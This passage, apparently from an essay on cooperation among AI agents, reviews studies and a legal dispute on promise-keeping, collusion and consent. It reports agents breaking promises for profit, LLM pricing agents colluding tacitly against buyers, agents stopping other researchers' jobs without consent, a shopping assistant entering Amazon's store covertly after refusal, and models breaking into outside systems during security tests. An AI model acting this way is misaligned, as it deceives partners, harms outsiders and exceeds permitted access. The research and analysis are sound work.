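In the Prisoner's Dilemma with new partners and the short record, the average was 54 on the same scale when the chance of another round was 70%, but only 32 when it was 90%. This seems to contradict the theory, because a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. The scoring may explain part of the difference. It gives early rounds more weight when the game is likely to end soon, so if cooperation tends to fade over time, the average will be higher at 70% even if the agents behave identically.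 Cooperation may fade, since models with new partners cooperated more with an agent that had no history than with one that had just cooperated.

### Selection for higher payoffs

Users will probably switch to whichever agents earn the most, which could drive out cooperative ones. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal numbers of each model and letting the more successful ones become more common over 1,000 steps. The average fell from 7 to 2 without a mechanism, but rose to 99 or 100 with repetition, mediators or contracts. Agents that cooperated under the right conditions became more common because they earned more than those that didn't.

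In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff at the start but became one of the worst performers as the population changed. It had apparently depended on partners that were easy to exploit.

The result is encouraging for people who want rules that make cooperation worthwhile, but it covers only six fixed models. No new strategies could appear during the simulation, and it included no agent built specifically to find loopholes in the contracts. Tewolde and colleagues also couldn't run this analysis for interactions with changing partners, where cooperation was weakest to begin with.

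### Whether promises hold without enforcement

The three studies differ in ways that make their figures hard to compare directly:

| Study | Who played | Could they leave? | What supported the agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Han | 18 simulated strategies | Yes, for a fixed payoff | Nothing, or a reward |
| Sajja and colleagues | Three language models against scripted partners | They could stop performing, but this counted as a breach | The partner's response, or a warning in the prompt |
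| Tewolde and colleagues | Six language models, mixed together | They could refuse a contract or mediator, but not leave the game | Automatic payments, a mediator's rule, or future rounds |

Unenforced promises have some value. Contracts in ContractSim brought both sides most of what they expected, and repeated dealings with the same partner produced a good deal of cooperation without an outside enforcer. But an agent instructed to maximise profit can't be relied on to keep its word when breaking it is more profitable. That was true of recent models with strong reasoning, and older models had behaved similarly in CT-Bench, the board game with breakable promises. The bicycle buyer is therefore safer not paying in full before delivery, and using escrow when the seller is a stranger.

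This supports the view that the rules must make cooperation worthwhile. It is weaker evidence that public institutions are needed, because a private platform could collect deposits or enforce payments, as the software did in Tewolde and colleagues' games. It also doesn't show that AI agents are naturally dishonest, since adding one sentence greatly reduced the breaches in ContractSim.

None of the three studies combines different language models, contracts the models negotiated themselves, and a real chance to leave for something better. An experiment combining all three would let agents sign contracts with each other, then offer some of them an outside deal partway through. Those agents could fulfill the contract, cancel it openly, or keep what they had received and stop performing. Researchers would vary the value of the outside deal and randomly assign each market to one of three conditions: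 no enforcement, a public record of past conduct, or deposits that agents automatically lose if they cheat. They would repeat the markets many times so that agents could learn whether threatened penalties were actually imposed.

If agents mostly cancelled openly and seldom cheated, simple cancellation rules might be enough, and strict penalties for leaving could do more harm than good. If they cheated whenever an outside deal was attractive, and a public record made little difference, agents that don't know each other would need deposits or escrow for almost any promise that an agent could gain by breaking.

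## What happens to people who never agreed?

An agreement that all sides keep can still hurt somebody else. If the agents for every bicycle dealer in a town promised each other never to sell below 80 and kept that promise, a buyer with a limit of 60 couldn't buy a bicycle there, even though he was free to refuse every offer and nobody broke a promise to him. Outsiders can also lose when many agents draw on a shared resource, or when an agent does something to someone who refused or was never asked.

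### Prices that stay high without an agreement

The dealers' agents may not need to promise anything. Suppose two online shops sell the same bicycle light, which costs each of them 10. Ten customers an hour will buy one at any price up to 20. They go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. If both shops charge 20, each sells five lights an hour and earns 50. If one cuts its price to 19, it sells all ten and earns 90 an hour until the other matches the cut, after which each earns 45.

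The cut therefore brings in an extra 40 an hour at first and costs 5 an hour afterwards. The loss cancels the gain after eight times as long as the other shop took to react, which is eight weeks if its owner checks prices once a week and eight minutes if her software checks every minute. Fast software also lets a shop try a higher price at little cost, because it can go back down a minute later if its rival doesn't follow. Two shops with such software can end up charging 20 without exchanging a message, though full competition would bring the price close to 10. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. Competition law has trouble with it because the law mostly prohibits agreements, and the shops haven't made one.

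*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats collusion as one of three ways groups of AI agents can go wrong. In the other two, agents fail to cooperate when they should, either because they can't coordinate or because their goals conflict. Collusion is cooperation that harms other people, so making agents better at cooperating can make collusion worse.

In an early demonstration with language models, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market (*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, 2024). Nobody told the agents to collude, but they soon charged more than firms in full competition would. Small, harmless-looking changes to their instructions changed prices a lot, and the agents' avoidance of price wars seems to explain part of the result.

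Newer evidence comes from a pricing game in Tewolde and colleagues' *CoopEval*, though the paper was not testing effects on third parties. The models designed mediators and contracts that moved two rival sellers most of the way from undercutting each other to full cooperation. The game has no buyers, but if it did, they would pay more as the sellers cooperated more. Mechanisms that make cooperation worthwhile can therefore also help a cartel.

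The Cooperative AI Foundation wants developers to train agents to cooperate more and collude less. An agent can't distinguish the two using only its own side's payoffs, because it also has to know who else the deal affects. A public rule, such as letting shops change prices only once a day, could help without relying on the agent's judgement, but neither shop has a reason to propose it. Under that rule, the first shop to cut its price would earn an extra 960 before the other could respond, and the gain would last eight more days.

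### A repair that everyone wants and nobody funds

Cooperation can also fail because people do better by staying out of it. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (2000) accept Coase's idea that people who bargain freely will reach an efficient deal, but point out that people must first choose to take part.

Suppose ten cyclists use a damaged path. A repair costs 100 and is worth 30 to each of them, or 300 in total. Those who come to a meeting bargain perfectly and split the cost equally whenever the repair is worth more than 100 to them combined, which takes at least four cyclists. If all ten come, each pays 10 and gains 20. But a cyclist who stays home while the other nine pay gains the full 30.

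If exactly four come, each pays 25 and gains 5, and none of them would do better by leaving, because three can't fund the repair. That outcome is stable, but ten identical cyclists have no obvious way to choose the four. If each decides independently, they come with a probability *p* at which coming and staying home are equally good. Coming gains a cyclist 5 if exactly three others come. If *k* others come and *k* is at least four, it costs the cyclist 100/(*k* + 1) for a repair that would have happened anyway. So *p* must satisfy:

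5 × P(*k* = 3) = Σ P(*k*) × 100/(*k* + 1), summed over *k* ≥ 4

| Number of cyclists | Chance that each one comes | Chance of a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 19% |
| 10 | 13% | 3% |

Talking costs nothing in this example, and everyone who comes bargains perfectly. More beneficiaries make the repair more valuable and less likely.

A contract could require all ten cyclists to sign before it takes effect. Each cyclist would then gain 20 by signing and nothing by refusing. But if nine sign and one refuses, the nine can sign a new contract without that condition, pay about 11 each and still gain about 19. A cyclist who expects this has a reason to refuse. An escrow program can hold the nine to the first contract, but it can't stop them from signing a second one.

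Language models don't always behave like these cyclists. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool ended below 120, there was a known probability *p* that a disaster would destroy everyone's remaining units. If all six contribute 20, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, so contributing is better for the group only if *p* is above one half.

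Five models played with copies of themselves, and four of them contributed roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five contributed even when the risk was zero and paying could only lose them money. At a risk of 10%, each player ends with 20 if everyone pays an equal share, compared with an expected 36 if nobody pays. Several models correctly identified which choice had the higher expected payoff at a given risk, but their contributions hardly changed. This willingness to pay helps others who share a pool with such agents, but it can leave the people whose money the agents spend worse off.

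The generosity was also fragile. When the prompt stated that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, most of the models contributed less at zero risk. In groups that mixed two models, one player that stopped contributing in the last round could make the group miss its target, even when the others had contributed exactly their share. If the risk of losing everything is 90% and the pool is 2 short at 118 because one player held back 2, the other five, who kept 20 each, will end with an average of 2 each.

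Within any one group, agents that contribute less earn more. When Huynh and colleagues simulated agents copying higher earners in a single group of six, the least generous model did best and groups failed more often. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, a model that contributed exactly its share did best at moderate and high risk. Generous agents may therefore last longer if users compare each agent with the whole market instead of with its immediate neighbours.

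### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

People who share a budget or a calendar affect one another even when none of them has agreed to a deal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested whether they do better with an agent each or with one agent that serves them all. Their four simulated settings were:

- researchers who share an overnight budget for AI use that is too small for all their jobs
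- programmers who want their fixes merged before a deadline and share one or two test machines
- patients who need urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic
- groups who share a food order or a booking

The table gives results for two of the five models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The separate agents could send one another messages.

| Setting | Claude Opus 5, one for all | Claude Opus 5, one each | Claude Sonnet 5, one for all | Claude Sonnet 5, one each |
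|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging fixes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents.

Selfishness explains only part of this. In the research setting, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%. In the shared orders and bookings, somebody nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but when that agent committed, it had the request in view only 47% to 67% of the time.

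GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so the group's total could be higher even when a researcher whose job was stopped was worse off.

In the clinic example, it is clearer who never agreed. The calendar is full, so each urgent patient takes the slot of someone with a routine appointment, who was not on the call. Paliskara and colleagues counted a case as a success only if the agents also rebooked that person. Most bargaining tests don't include such people in the score.

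Agents can crowd a shared resource even when any one of them would do better by switching to another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had one last job to send to service A or service B. A could complete six jobs and B two. All nine learned that A was working again after an outage. In all 24 runs of one condition with a Haiku model, every agent chose A, so three jobs failed while B went unused. An agent that switched to B would have been certain to succeed, compared with a six in nine chance at A. The agents had identical prompts and could not see one another's choices, so nothing led them to choose differently from one another. A mix of models, or an instruction to choose at random, might have worked better.

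A single agent scored better, but that doesn't show that everyone would consent to one. It sees every request and can drop the least valuable job, and the owner of that job might well prefer an agent of their own. Simpler measures also closed much of the gap. At the clinic, instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call raised Opus 5's score from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. For shared orders, the researchers reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of those cases, compared with 46% in a rerun without the block. Each measure worked because somebody had authority over the shared system and knew what usually went wrong in it.

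### Shopping agents that Amazon refused

The third kind of outsider has been asked and has refused. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use its store. The assistant used the store anyway, and Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*).

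The word "covertly" matters because a browser can send a website a line of text showing that an AI agent is active. Perplexity chose not to send one, which made the assistant harder to block.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge issued a preliminary order against Perplexity, on the grounds that Comet entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended that order and then cancelled it on 4 August. Judge Smith wrote for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) that users themselves access Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. He added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

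The narrow ruling leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, for example under tort law, and leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In the latest known step, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

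By then Amazon had also blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes a popup telling shoppers that an unauthorised agent violates conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords.

Both sides of this dispute can appeal to consent, since the shopper agreed to use the assistant and Amazon refused to deal with it. A rule that every interaction must be voluntary doesn't decide whose choice counts. That depends on whether the assistant is acting as the shopper, using his own account, or as an outsider entering Amazon's property. Amazon's demand that the assistant identify itself seems the stronger part of its case, because nobody can refuse an agent they can't recognise. Its refusal is easier to question, since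 Amazon sells its own AI agents and has a reason to keep out competitors.

Smaller websites have less power to keep agents out. Many use robots.txt, a file in which they ask automated visitors to stay away from some or all pages. Kadaboina cites a 2025 survey of 30 deployed agents. Only 6 came with an explicit statement that their crawlers respect the file, and 16 had no clear statement. Those 16 may still respect the file, but a site's owner can't be sure. AI models also broke into the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests in 2026, as Anthropic described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

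### Property, liability and small groups

People who trust consent have an answer to each of these cases. Clear property rights settle whose refusal counts. Liability makes an agent's owner pay for harm to outsiders, so nobody needs every outsider's consent beforehand. When a decision must bind a group, they want it to bind the smallest group that can handle it. For example, the people who use a path should make the decisions about it.

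Property rights would have stopped the agents that shut down other researchers' jobs, and software can enforce them by giving each agent access only to its own jobs. But Opus 5 agents never touched anyone else's jobs, and their teams still achieved less than half of what the single agent did. A ban on interference would protect each researcher, but it wouldn't make the group use its budget well. Letting the agents buy and sell shares of the budget, much as Miller and Drexler proposed for processor time, might solve that problem and would be a good next experiment.

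Liability works best when the harm is large and easy to trace, as when a delivery robot breaks someone's leg. It does little for the customers who pay 20 for a bicycle light. Together they overpay by nearly 100 an hour, but each overpays by only 10, which no customer will sue over, and the shops have made no agreement that a court could punish.

The case for small groups has some experimental support. Paliskara and colleagues added a leader to the teams that shared a research budget, while each researcher kept a separate agent. When the leader was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than a single agent serving everyone. Teams of sixteen also improved, but by less. But a small group can't contain every effect, such as high prices, which affect everyone who buys a light, wherever the shops are.

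### Whether cheap bargaining changes this

The usual objection to asking everyone is that it costs too much. Suppose a company would gain 20 a day by flying delivery drones over a street of 30 households, and each household would need 0.5 a day to make up for the noise, or 15 in total. After the company compensated everyone, 5 would be left to share. But if each household spends time worth 1 a day on negotiations, the talks cost 30, which is more than the 5 available. If household agents can do the same work for 0.05 each, the talks cost 1.5 and leave 3.5.

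In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to greatly reduce the cost of searching, communicating and making contracts. They think cheaper ways to learn what people want will make new kinds of market possible. They also expect new problems, such as congestion, and leave open whether people will be better off overall.

Easier communication removes only one obstacle to a deal. If every household must agree, any one of them can block it. Even if each has only a 5% chance of demanding more than the company can pay, all 30 agree just 21% of the time. Households also have a reason to exaggerate how much the noise bothers them, just as bicycle sellers have a reason to overstate the lowest price they would accept. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that negotiators could tell an AI mediator what compromises they would accept, and the mediator would erase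 this information if no deal was possible. That would help a politician who can't be seen to compromise, but negotiators could still give the mediator false figures.

In the cycle path example, bargaining was already free, and it failed because people gained by staying out of it. Agents that cost nothing to run would not change that incentive. An agent also can't negotiate with people nobody has identified, or with people who have no agent and don't know that a deal affects them.

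When the affected people are few and easy to find, agents that cost little to run should make it practical to ask them, which strengthens the view that consent is enough. For larger groups, a vote is more likely to work. The households on the street could decide by majority, with a payment to every household, so that no single one could block the drone flights by asking for too much. A household that voted no would still have drones overhead, though it had agreed at most to live there.
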